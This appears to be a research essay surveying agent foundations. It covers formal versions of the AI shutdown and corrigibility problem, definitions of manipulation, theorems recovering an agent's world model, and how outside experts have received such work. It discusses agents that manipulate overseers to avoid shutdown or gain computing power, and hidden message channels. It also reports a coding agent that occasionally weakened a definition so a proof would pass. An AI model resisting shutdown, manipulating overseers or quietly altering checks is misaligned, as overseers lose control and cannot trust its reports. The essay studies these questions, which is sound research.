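| Ranked objectives | Five scores with fixed priorities | The assistant waits, tells the truth and keeps the switch usable | Learning the scores correctly; misleading truths |
| Thorstad's restatement | Specified circumstances and a request | Nothing, as it is a statement of the task | A definition of a request; a model of the agent |

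### Does anyone define manipulation?

Soares and colleagues come closest to a formula when they describe an action that gives up some utility under U_N and makes a press less likely. They add that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An agent might put extra effort into making sure that a new machine obeys shutdown commands, and this might reassure its programmers, who then leave the button alone. This fits the formula, but nobody would call it manipulation. Conversely, the arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails breaks the rule against causing a press but gives up no utility under U_N.

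Thornley writes that there seems to be no simple formula for recognizing manipulation of the button. His model has only probabilities, so it represents a forged fire alarm and an honest warning the same way if both raise the chance of a press from 0.4 to 0.9. The question doesn't arise in the basic off-switch game, because the robot has no way to talk to the human.

Vigilance rules out threats and lies an agent uses to avoid shutdown, but Carey and Everitt admit that it permits other manipulation. An agent might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would let it continue because the cure outweighs the manipulation. An agent could even manipulate someone into being vigilant. The 2015 condition says that an agent must not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive, and Carey and Everitt think that formalizing this directly would probably require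 a definition of intent. They defined behaviour instead because it is easier to test.

Only Nayebi defines truthfulness. Each message has a set of situations in which it is true, and the assistant scores 1 if everything it says is true of the actual situation and −1 otherwise. This definition is exact but matches honesty poorly. The assistant can't see the whole situation, so an honest mistake scores −1. A mower that truthfully reports "the front lawn is finished" but doesn't mention that it is cutting down the roses scores 1, as does a mower that says nothing.

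None of these versions has an accepted definition of manipulation or deception. Shutdown is not much better defined. The models represent it as a variable, a final state or a list of permitted actions, but Soares and colleagues ask what it would mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building. If its machines stop at once, they may endanger people nearby, but if the agent first dismantles everything, parts of it have to keep running for days. Carey and Everitt raise the same question about a system that runs an electricity network.

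### One problem or several?

These versions can't all be exact statements of the same requirement, because they give different answers in a simple case. Suppose the mower discovers it is about to cut a power cable and warns its owner, who presses the button. Under the 2015 formal properties, U must not give the mower an incentive to cause a press, and in Thornley's model the warning counts as causing one. Thorstad's version allows the warning. Carey and Everitt's definition may even require something like it, because an agent has to ensure that the human asks for shutdown when continuing would be worse.

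*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, shows an even sharper difference between them. It proposes agents whose goal is to be shut down, so that an AI system that escapes human control will switch itself off instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might do something terrible to make people shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem isn't so serious. Their agent breaks the rule against causing shutdown, but that alone doesn't disqualify it under Thorstad's version.

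The shutdown problem and the off-switch game are also connected. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the three-condition shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game, the broader framework behind the off-switch game, by adding a shutdown instruction to each of the human's and the robot's possible acts. This doesn't prove that the two problems have the same solutions, whereas mathematicians did prove that the rival definitions of computability are equivalent. Carey and Everitt prove a stronger link. Under certain conditions, including caution and enough uncertainty about human values, an agent that shuts down whenever it should must also leave room for the human's instruction and follow it.

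Nayebi proves that in his one-round game, an assistant can meet the formal shutdown conditions and still be harmful on average, because its human makes bad decisions. He also proves that an assistant can be beneficial and break the conditions. An agent that meets Carey and Everitt's definition can't be harmful on average, because the definition also requires the human to be vigilant. So I would count at least two problems. Soares and colleagues and Thornley state versions of one, about an agent's incentives to interfere with a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt's paper and "The Off-Switch Game" address the other, about when a person's power to stop an agent leads to good results.

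Parts of both are exact enough to settle, and some are settled. The off-switch game has a definite answer for a human who never errs. Thornley's theorems stand unless someone finds a mistake in a proof. No agent can have all five properties of 2015 if we read them strictly. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N-maximizer until someone presses the button won't give up 0.1 utility to repair that button or to make a successor obey it, so it can't also preserve its shutdown behaviour when that means giving up utility. Soares and colleagues concluded that these two requirements were in tension and asked what each should mean.

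If we read the properties less strictly, we need to know how much an agent should give up to stay correctable. Under causal indifference, the designer sets this with the penalty k, and the mower will accept a loss of up to k to make repairs. Soares and colleagues point out that the amount can't be unlimited, or the agent would waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. They asked in 2015 how much an agent should give up, and none of the later versions gives a figure or a rule for finding one.

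## Could agency be something that has no exact theory?

After more than a decade of work on corrigibility, researchers have no agreed definition of manipulation, and they dispute what it means to pursue a goal competently. They may just need more time, or words like "agent", "goal" and "belief" may be too loose for any exact theory. We call a person, a company, a wasp and a chess program agents because they resemble one another in various ways, but they may have no single property in common. If so, researchers could define one part of the concept after another and never arrive at a theory of the whole.

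Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave this doubt its best-known form in a 2018 essay on what he called "realism about rationality". He compared two useful scientific concepts, momentum and evolutionary fitness. An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Fitness is central to biology, but no biologist can write a short formula for a beetle's fitness, because it depends on the beetle's whole body, genes and surroundings. Realists about rationality, in Ngo's sense, expect intelligence and good reasoning to be like momentum, while Ngo suspected that they are more like fitness.

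One belief he attributed to realists is that a given body of evidence supports one objectively right degree of belief, even for someone with limited computing power. Someone who believes this should expect a single right probability, after ten seconds' thought, that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, but logical induction doesn't supply one.

Ngo had similar doubts about goals. He once told a friend that our moral preferences might contradict one another, and that we could live with this as we do with inconsistent tastes in food. The friend replied that such a contradiction would wreck the thinking of a far more intelligent version of Ngo. Ngo answered that there might be no single right way to scale him up. We can infer that a woman running down a platform wants to catch her train, but "what she wants" might no longer mean anything definite if her brain were a thousand times larger.

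### What biologists do with fitness

Abram Demski, one of the two authors of "Embedded Agency", replied that he also thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, and that this mattered less than Ngo supposed. Biologists have built a good deal of theory on fitness. Another participant, Daniel Filan, mentioned the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. If offspring inherit the trait unchanged, the equation is

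change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average of w

where z is an individual's trait, w is its number of offspring, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two rise together. Suppose half the beetles in a wood have legs 10 mm long and leave one offspring each, and the other half have legs 12 mm long and leave three. The average leg length goes from 11 mm to 11.5 mm. The covariance is 1 and the average number of offspring is 2, so the equation also gives a rise of 0.5 mm.

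The equation is exact, although nobody can calculate w by looking at a beetle. A concept can therefore have an exact role in a theory even if there is no procedure for applying it. Utility is already used this way in theorems about agents, including Carey and Everitt's.

Ngo accepted part of this reply. He had no objection to the concept of fitness, but "perfect fitness" made no sense to him, because a beetle that lived forever and had unlimited offspring isn't an ideal that real beetles approach. He suspected perfect rationality made no more sense, and he thought AIXI, logical induction and decision theory were all about it. Demski objected that logical induction is about how a limited reasoner improves, though he admitted that reflective oracles still involve infinite computing power.

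Ngo's restated doubt applies fairly well to logical induction, whose theorems are about the long run, but not to the bounded version of Löb's theorem, which is about specific programs with limited searches.

*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about this debate, separates Ngo's doubt from one raised by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Ngo doubted that an exact theory existed, while Shah mainly doubted that researchers could find one precise enough to help build safe AI. Programmers who write "x + y" can ignore the circuits that do the adding because the circuits almost never fail, and this reliability lets engineers stack many layers on top of one another. A rough theory supports only about one step, as when doctors who know that bacteria evolve warn against overusing antibiotics. Shah thought real AI systems were at least two steps away from any theory of rational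 agents. Filan answered that people had built governments and companies using rough theories, and Shah replied that those were one step away from the theories.

Shah may be right, but an open problem can be stated exactly and still be useless, so his argument doesn't affect whether questions about agency are well-posed.

Researchers don't have to be realists to work on the subject, either. One wrote during the debate that they didn't believe in a true rationality or a true decision theory, and studied agent foundations because they were still confused about the things we use those words to describe. Carnap would have had no objection, since an explication can be better or worse than its rivals even if the world contains no hidden definition for it to match. Ngo later wrote, in a comment on Altair's *Agent foundations*, that his position had changed "dramatically" and was now very close to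 the realism he had criticized. He didn't cite a new result there as the reason.

### What should a theory of agents be tested on?

Altair's post describes agent foundations as neither ordinary mathematics nor ordinary science. Mathematicians can study any axioms they like, whereas he wants to understand something real. Scientists usually observe something and look for the laws behind it. Altair thinks we already know the laws behind AI, such as the mathematics of computation, and have to work out what they will produce. For example, we would like to know what fraction of powerful systems would seek resources and resist shutdown whatever their final goals were. He can't experiment on such systems because they don't exist yet, and he thinks existing AI models don't show the behaviour he is trying to understand.

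The outside critic who wrote the longest reply named two existing subjects on which a theory of agency could be tested, humans and current AI models. Humans are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and anyone can question an AI model cheaply and as often as they like. People are well described as agents in some respects and badly in others, and the critic wanted a theory of agency to predict which. If a theory implied nothing about people or current AI, the critic saw no reason to trust its predictions about the first very powerful AI.

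Altair's reply came closer to the critic's view than his post had. He wrote that he wanted a theory of agency in general, one that would make testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and that he had meant only that running experiments wouldn't help him at present.

In the meantime he has test cases. *My research agenda in agent foundations*, an earlier text of his, lists humans, biological evolution, a ball rolling down a hill, a gas at equilibrium and a cap that keeps water in a bottle, and he expects a good framework to make clear what each is. A definition that counted anything that reliably ends up in a narrow range of states would count the ball as an agent. These cases are weaker tests than the stories used to test definitions of causation. People don't have firm opinions about whether evolution is an agent, so a definition that counts it as one hasn't obviously failed.

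### Reading beliefs from choices

A better test of Ngo's doubt is whether anyone has made one of the loose words exact. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that does this for "belief", at least for agents that stay competent when their surroundings change.

A thermostat isn't such an agent. It keeps a room warm as long as its output runs a heater. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead, it makes a cold room colder. A system that kept succeeding after any such rewiring would need to take account of which mechanism does what. Richens and Everitt show that an observer can recover that information from the system's choices.

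Suppose a medical program picks one of two drugs for each patient and scores a point for every cure. Drug A works only on people with a certain gene, and drug B only on people without it. The program can't see who has the gene, but we control the fraction α of its patients who do, and we tell the program what it is. Let a be drug A's cure rate among people with the gene, and b drug B's cure rate among people without it. The average scores are then

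drug A: αa

drug B: (1 − α)b

We raise α from zero until the program switches from drug B to drug A. If it switches at α = 0.4, then 0.4a = 0.6b, so the program is choosing as if a were 1.5 times b.

That ratio fits cure rates of 90 and 60 per cent, but also 60 and 40 per cent. To tell these apart, we give every patient the gene and arrange for drug B to cure a fraction β of them. Drug A then scores a and drug B scores β. If the program switches from A to B when β reaches 0.9, it is treating a as 0.9, and the ratio then gives 0.6 for b. These are in effect the program's beliefs about the two drugs, found without looking inside it.

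Real programs make mistakes. A program's regret is the difference between the best possible average score and its own. If the true cure rates are 0.9 and 0.6 and the program's regret never exceeds 0.03, it can choose the wrong drug only when α is between 0.38 and 0.42. We would then infer a ratio between about 1.4 and 1.6, instead of exactly 1.5.

The general theorem concerns a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences and a table of probabilities for each variable. An intervention may set a variable to a chosen value, replace it with some function of itself, or hide some of what the agent normally sees. Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ under every such intervention. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all diagrams that meet their technical conditions, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that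 affects its score. The exceptions are coincidences, such as two influences that cancel perfectly. For small δ, the bound on the model's error grows in proportion to δ. If δ is zero, the choices determine the arrows and the probabilities exactly. The proof repeats the drug experiment for each probability in turn.

The theorem assumes we know the agent's goal. A program that switches drugs at α = 0.4 might instead believe that the two drugs are equally effective and value curing a patient with the gene 1.5 times as much as curing one without. It would make the same choices in that experiment. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, we can't recover both an agent's goal and its model from behaviour alone, even in principle. So Richens and Everitt give "belief" an exact meaning by taking "goal" as given.

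They also assume that the agent's decision doesn't change the variables that determine its score. This holds in the drug example, because the choice of drug doesn't affect whether a patient has the gene, but not in chess, where a move changes every later position.

A follow-up from 2025, by Richens, Everitt and David Abel, covers agents whose actions have a chain of consequences. Here the agent has to be reasonably good at a large family of goals, each made up of many steps, and we choose the goals. Its policy then determines the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. If the goals consist of n sub-goals in sequence, the error in each recovered probability is at most some constant times

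1/√n

so making the goals a hundred times longer cuts the bound to a tenth. This holds even for agents that usually fail, though more capable agents reveal more accurate models.

A simple case shows why longer goals help. A robot will push a sticky door n times, and we ask it to commit beforehand to the door opening either at least k times or fewer than k times. A capable robot picks the more likely result, so the value of k at which its choice switches is close to the average number of times the door would open in n pushes. A less capable robot may choose wrongly when the two results are about equally likely. But as a fraction of n, the range of k where this can happen shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

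Neither theorem is about what is inside the agent. We could print a table listing the right drug for every value of α and β to two decimal places, and a clerk who looked up each answer would make almost the same choices as the program. Anyone with the whole table could work out the cure rates, although nothing in the table represents a gene or a cure. People say that a capable agent must "contain" a model of its world, but the theorems support this only in the sense that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices.

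Levine turns the first theorem into an open problem. The method for recovering the model assumes unlimited exact information about the agent's policy, but in practice we see one choice at a time. He fixes a finite diagram with yes-or-no variables, a known utility function and an agent with regret at most δ, and asks how many experiments it takes to determine the arrows and estimate the probabilities to within a margin η. He suggests starting with diagrams that have only two variables. Some margins will be impossible to achieve with any number of experiments. If the medical program always switches drugs at 0.42, more trials will only make us more confident of the wrong ratio. A full answer therefore has to give the smallest margin that each δ allows. Statisticians could judge such an answer without taking a view on what an agent is.

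### Must something that acts like an agent be built like one?

The example of the clerk with the table raises a question that agent foundations researchers had been asking for some years. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth (2022) described his own version of the question in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* and offered a bounty for progress on it. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* states a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure.

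Dovetail would welcome either answer. If the conjecture is true, we could put a lower limit on how much of an agent an AI system is from its observed performance alone. If it is false, some systems perform reliably across many environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous.

In the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, people have suggested counterexamples. One is a virus that spreads through a population and steers everyone into coughing. The virus has no plan, but one could reply that a planner must have built it. Another is a nuclear bomb, which affects distant objects very reliably. But it scatters them into disorder, and there are so many disordered states that this hardly counts as hitting a narrow target. According to the same discussion, a disproof would have to show that nothing basically like the claim is true. Nobody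 could show this until someone had specified which claims are basically like it.

In early 2024 a team of seven at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, tried to do better. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes how they divided the world into an environment and a "policy", a neutral word for something that may or may not be an agent. The two take turns exchanging observations and actions, as AIXI and its environment do. The team then imagined running every policy in a large class of environments and discarding the policies that did badly.

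The environments have to vary a lot. In a maze without loops, a policy that always follows the left-hand wall will find the exit, but nobody would call that rule an agent. The team's working idea of an agent's structure has three parts: a model of the world that improves with experience, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of different actions, and a representation of values for choosing among those results.

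Look-up tables are the main obstacle. For any policy that performs well, there is a table that lists the action the policy would take after each possible history of observations. The table produces the same behavior without doing any planning, but it is enormous. If the environment sends one of two signals at each step, a table for 100 steps needs more than 10³⁰ rows. The team therefore limited the length of a policy's description. A ten-line program can't do much, so they required the limit to be high enough to allow at least one real agent.

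They hoped for a theorem of the form

S(π) ≥ f(T, ε, L)

where S(π) is the degree of agent structure in policy π, T is how long it runs, ε is how far its performance falls short of the ideal, and L is the limit on its length. As T grows, ε shrinks and L falls towards its lowest permitted value, f should approach the score of an ideal agent. Someone who knew an AI model's size, running time and performance could then calculate the least amount of agent structure it must have.

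The attempt stopped at this point. The inequality is trivially true if f is always zero, and otherwise has no definite meaning because the team hadn't defined S. They also left open which environments to include and how to measure performance. They call the result "still not a conjecture". They acknowledged that the limit might depend on the order in which the three quantities change, and that some policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure. They set aside embedded agents because their setup treats the policy and environment as separate from the start.

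The limit on length rules out the tables, but it isn't clear that it favours planners. A short policy might be a set of clever rules of thumb, similar to following the left-hand wall but longer. Whether such a set counts as a planning module depends entirely on S. Richens and Everitt could prove their theorem because they defined an agent's model in terms of its choices and made no claim about its internal workings. The agent structure problem is about those workings, so it needs a different definition.

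### Do different exact accounts agree?

If "agent" names a single thing, exact accounts of it that start from different places should match, as the definitions of computation did in the 1930s. Levine compares two. Economists describe an agent as something that maximizes expected utility. Some neuroscientists describe it as something that predicts what it will observe and acts to make its predictions true. This predictor has a goal distribution g, which gives high probability to the observations it wants, and it chooses the policy π with the lowest value of

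Σₜ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σₜ I(zₜ; xₜ)

where xₜ is the observation at time t, zₜ is the hidden state of the world, and I is the amount of information that the observation should give about that state. The quantity −log g(xₜ) measures how surprising an observation is relative to the goal. For an animal whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C, cold is surprising, so it looks for warmth.

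If we define the utility of an observation as log g, then minimizing the first sum is the same as maximizing expected utility, and we can write any bounded utility function over observations in this way. The second sum makes the predictor differ from a utility maximizer, because it leads the predictor to value information for its own sake. Suppose the animal can glance at a pond to learn its depth, but doesn't care how deep it is and will never act on the answer. The predictor looks anyway, though a utility maximizer would gain nothing by looking.

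The two accounts agree about a great deal but disagree about idle curiosity. They match more closely than philosophers' accounts of actual causation do, but they aren't equivalent. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both begin with the same list of states, observations and actions. A doctoral thesis, *Formal Approaches to a Definition of Agents*, starts without that list. Within a simple kind of random process, it looks for patterns across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable, and treats these patterns as candidate agents. A proof that such a method picks out the same systems as expected utility would be much stronger evidence.

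Beliefs raise a similar question. Two agents might predict equally well using models with different hidden variables, and there might then be no way to translate one agent's concepts into the other's. Levine reports that Wentworth and David Lorell have found conditions under which a translation must exist, even if the conditions hold only approximately. So how loose the word "belief" is depends partly on how often real minds meet such conditions.

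One participant in agent foundations has proposed trying to prove that the field's project is impossible, so that researchers don't just fail and drift away. The proposal follows Immanuel Kant, who distinguished three concepts of God and argued that none had enough content to support a proof of God's existence. A critic of agent foundations would similarly list every level of abstraction at which someone could define agency, from pure mathematics down to particular machines, and show that the definitions at each level imply too little to be useful. But the proposer admits that the list of concepts is far from complete, and that it is unclear how anyone would know when it was complete.

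To prove that agency has no exact theory, someone would first have to define what counts as a theory of agency, and realists could reject that definition as too narrow. Logicians likewise had to define "method" before they could prove that no method solves Hilbert's tenth problem. Impossibility proofs can still rule out particular lists of demands, as they did for coherent probabilities in arithmetic. Positive theorems are limited too. Richens and Everitt have shown that every agent of a certain kind, whether a person or a program, has something exact that corresponds to its beliefs about causes. But they assumed the agent's goals, so their theorem would hold even if "goal" turned out to be as loose a word as Ngo feared.

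## Have outside experts accepted any of these as open problems?

If a question about agency is an open problem, people who had no part in posing it should be able to work on it and agree when somebody has solved it. The most recent evidence on this is a survey that Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, wrote in September 2026 to draw other mathematicians into AI safety. He arranged it by field, so that logicians and algebraists can go straight to the material they know, and included eight open problems for people with no experience in AI safety.

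Two of the eight open problems come from the theory of agents. One is about the length of proofs in the bounded version of Löb's theorem, and the other is about how many experiments it takes to recover an agent's model of the world from its choices. The other six are about neural networks. None of the eight is about embedded agency, logical counterfactuals or corrigibility. Levine describes logical induction as one answer to how confident a program should be about what an unfamiliar program will do, but he attaches no open problem to it. His closest idea to corrigibility is steerability, the extent to which developers and users can change a running system's behaviour in predictable ways by simple means. Steerability is about whether an intervention works, whereas Soares and colleagues also cared about what a system does beforehand to avoid one.

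In one of the neural-network problems, Levine avoids having to define the word "goal". Researchers had trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent kept going right. We would like to know what goal it had learned, but "goal" has no agreed definition. Levine shrinks the game to one dimension and considers two rules, "move right" and "go to the coin", which agree whenever the coin is at the right-hand end. In a fraction ε of the training games, the coin's position is random. He asks how likely a trained network is to follow "move right" in a position where the rules differ, as a function of ε, the size of the network and how the input encodes the position. There is already a theorem for linear networks, but the problem is open for other networks, even those only two neurons wide.

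Levine admits that another of his problems lacks a definition. Some networks learn in steps, with long stretches of steady error between sudden drops. He wants a number for each stretch that measures the scarcity of nearby settings that perform almost as well. The usual definition applies only where no small change can reduce the error, which isn't true of these stretches. He therefore offers a candidate definition and a type of network simple enough for exact calculation, and asks others to prove or refute that the number rises as the error falls. People looking for the right definition of corrigibility also need a new concept, but they have no agreed claim to test it on.

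### Two hundred pages in one night

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable wrote about 200 pages of proposed open problems for Levine while he was asleep. He asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether they were open, well-posed and plausibly relevant to AI safety. He used the ones that passed, including the bounded Löb problem, to start a public repository. The repository opened with more than 100 pages of AI-drafted problems in eight research agendas.

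So a place on a list of open problems is now weaker evidence that anybody cares about the answer. Exact wording has become easy to produce, but people still have to check that it matches what they wanted to know. In *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding proposal on Manifund, the applicant reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, occasionally changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. Lean would still accept the proof. Suppose we want a proof that a robot lawnmower never disables its off-switch, and the AI system defines "disable" as "destroy". The proof could then be correct even if the mower can disconnect the switch.

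The applicant thinks having people write the statements helps if the statements are short compared with the proofs. The twin prime conjecture fits on one line, but a theorem about corrigibility needs definitions of the agent, its operators, their messages and shutdown. A mistake in any of these definitions can make the theorem irrelevant.

AI systems have also made it harder to know what to conclude when a precisely stated problem is still open. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that, as n grows, the maximum is eventually smaller than any fixed power of n with an exponent above 1, such as n^1.01. An OpenAI model disproved this in 2026, and nine mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers, published remarks on the disproof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim followed in September.

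Eighty years without a solution had been good evidence that Erdős's problem was hard. A problem from 2022 that is still open may be hard, or nobody may have given it to a capable model. If a model quickly settles an exact version of a question about agents, we still have to ask whether it was the right version. Even if a model proved new theorems about every version of the shutdown problem, we might still not know whether a mower should warn its owner about a power cable.

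### What other lists include

Some plainly exact problems in the 2022 paper on open-source game theory by Critch, Dennis and Russell are about as clear a case of recognized open problems as the field has, although they are small. One example is what two particular programs will do when they play each other. Stuart Russell is a professor at Berkeley and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Duclaux and colleagues, including the machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf, later settled some of these problems and corrected the paper.

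The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million led by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has published lists of research it wants to support. Much of its list for complexity theorists is about debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and hidden triggers that make a system misbehave. But one entry, on making heuristic arguments checkable by machine, is close to logical uncertainty. It is related to Christiano and colleagues' work on heuristic estimators, and one suggested project is to prove a conjecture that Eric Neyman published in 2025.

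Neyman's conjecture is about reversible circuits, which scramble strings of 3n bits in such a way that we can always recover the input from the output. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a typical circuit turns about 2ⁿ of them into outputs that also end in n zeros. If n is 10, that is about a thousand inputs out of a million. A circuit that did this to none of them would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something in its structure explained it. Neyman conjectures that there is an efficient checker with two properties:

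- For every circuit with this coincidence, some reasonably short explanation satisfies the checker.
- For at least 99 per cent of random circuits, no explanation does.

Complexity theorists can work on this without deciding what probability to give an unproved claim. A proof would support the idea that striking mathematical facts have reasons we can check.

Two questions in UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, another of the fund's lists, are close to embedded agency. The first is about agents that run computations as part of their thinking, as current systems do when they execute code or call other models. Researchers would have to formalize such an agent, find an efficient way for it to learn what program its internal computer is running, and prove a limit on how badly it performs. The second is how to replace the uncomputable prior that AIXI uses with one that still favours simple hypotheses but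 lets a computer find the best plan in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description.

UK AISI lists both among questions on which it knows of no earlier work, though it cites proposals by Vanessa Kosoy as a starting point for the prior. The time limit gives researchers a definite goal. But researchers asked to "formalise agents" must choose the model themselves, so two teams could both succeed and still disagree about which had answered the question. By offering money, the fund has accepted that the question is worth asking, and part of the work it wants to pay for is stating the question exactly.

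Researchers used a looser standard when collecting a list of open problems for ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on alignment theory. Kumar (2025), in *contributing to an open problems list*, asked for specific and broad directions. The organizers already had questions about heuristic arguments and some from the Causal Incentives group, whose members include Carey and Everitt. They also planned to cover scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge) and several other subjects.

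Quinn Dougherty replied with an idea for proving that a program contains no hidden message. He compared pairs of programs that always produce the same result, and certified a pair only if the two programs also had the same length, took the same number of steps, and either both had unused inputs or neither did. The definition was exact enough to write as code, but he was dissatisfied with it because he had no example of anything we would ordinarily call a message that could be sent through the hidden channel he had defined.

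### Who has built on the results?

Some of the field's results have appeared in ordinary academic journals and conferences. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem appeared in 2019 in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which had published Löb's theorem in 1955. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein presented their work on the grain of truth at the 2016 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and Carey and Everitt presented their definitions of control there in 2023. The short paper on logical induction appeared at a 2017 conference on rationality and knowledge that attracts economists, philosophers and computer scientists. Richens and Everitt's theorems about world-models appeared at two of the largest machine-learning conferences.

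Referees at such places judge whether a theorem is correct and interesting. They don't have to accept the informal question behind it, so later work by other people is better evidence that outside experts accept the question. The best example is again programs that read each other's code. J. V. Howard studied them in 1988 and Tennenholtz in 2004, before MIRI's researchers did. Since then, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have studied programs that cooperate without searching for proofs.

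Suppose a program cooperates outright with probability 0.05, and otherwise runs its opponent's code to see what the opponent would do against it and copies the result. When it plays a copy of itself, each simulation may start another, but on average the chain reaches about twenty programs before one cooperates outright. The earlier ones all copy that choice, so both players cooperate. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates one time in twenty, so unlike FairBot, it is slightly exploitable. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out what equilibria such programs can reach. They studied the same question of how transparent programs can cooperate but didn't use Löb's theorem, which suggests that the question doesn't depend on MIRI's way of answering it.

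Oesterheld and Conitzer have also asked whether people who send programs to play a game for them can change the programs' options and incentives so that none of these people does worse than before, even if they can't predict how the programs will play. This question can be stated exactly too, and Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the possible outcomes of the old and new games to describe which changes work.

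The philosophers Thornley, Goldstein, Robinson and Thorstad take the shutdown problem seriously enough to argue about it in detail, but much of their argument is about what to require of an agent. *Philosophical Studies* published Thornley's theorems and Goldstein and Robinson's proposal for shutdown-seeking AI. Another leading journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*, published a defence of functional decision theory by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein in 2020.

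### What reviewers made of the theorems

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, reviewed MIRI's research to decide how much to give it. MIRI sent five results it considered noteworthy, somewhat favouring work by newer staff, as Open Philanthropy had asked. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, reviewed four of the results, along with seven outside computer science professors and an outside graduate student. The remaining result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed it.

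Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output with what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about a proof-checking system. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work (Open Philanthropy, *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda*, 2016). But in its reply to the reviews, MIRI quotes the same reviewer's complaint that the paper included no case study using its method.

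Another outside reviewer read a paper that proposed a condition on probabilities for endless sequences of sentences in which each implies the next. The reviewer understood the condition but asked why anyone should care about such sequences. The reviewer also objected that the paper ignored how much computing was involved, and thought the researchers had lost sight of their original motivation. In Carnap's terms, the condition was exact, but the reviewer doubted its similarity to the original concept. The definition of logical induction later met part of the reviewer's criticism by limiting the traders' computing time.

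A MIRI staff member replied that some of the proofs were indeed easy once people knew what to look for, and that one had taken less than a week, but that the achievement was finding out what to look for. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the reviews are weak evidence about whether it had. But outsiders can accept good definitions quickly, as Church accepted Turing's definition of computability.

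The reviewers assessed how relevant the research was and how much progress it had made. They weren't asked whether the questions were well-posed, and nothing in Open Philanthropy's account suggests they had trouble understanding what the theorems claimed. The advisers generally didn't think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year but gave it $500,000. It called its judgment uncertain, partly because few people were clearly qualified to make it.

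Supporters of the research don't all expect the same benefit from it. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) sorts supporters' arguments into four kinds: the research might have incidental benefits, clear up confusion, supply exact specifications for safe systems, or help people predict what advanced systems will do. A theorem about agents with unlimited computing power will disappoint supporters who want a specification, but perhaps not those who want less confusion.

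In 2017 Dewey explained his own doubts about what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", which included logical uncertainty, decision theory and agents' models of the world. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, although two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of ideas. He thought mature research of this kind had about a 20 per cent chance of helping significantly if people did little other work on alignment, and about a 10 per cent chance given the alternatives.

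Dewey also reported that few AI researchers strongly supported this work, while several prominent ones were interested in corrigibility. So the researchers he consulted were more interested in corrigibility, which had no agreed precise statement, than in logical uncertainty, which had just gained one. They seem to have been judging the questions by importance, which is a good reason to work on a question but doesn't make it well-posed.

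Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced a further $3.75 million over three years, in large part because a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, but it now thought there was a much stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. This was only one expert's opinion, though it was about the result with the clearest definition and the strongest theorem.

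### Have too few people looked?

A defender of the field's questions could reply that hardly any outsiders have examined them. In 2016, eight people outside Open Philanthropy and its circle of advisers reviewed four papers. MIRI was not part of academia, and Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's way of communicating had sometimes put AI researchers off. Dewey considered MIRI's decision theory a significant advance in philosophy, relying on the judgment of a very small number of philosophers who had studied it seriously. He attributed its lack of support among other philosophers to social and communication difficulties.

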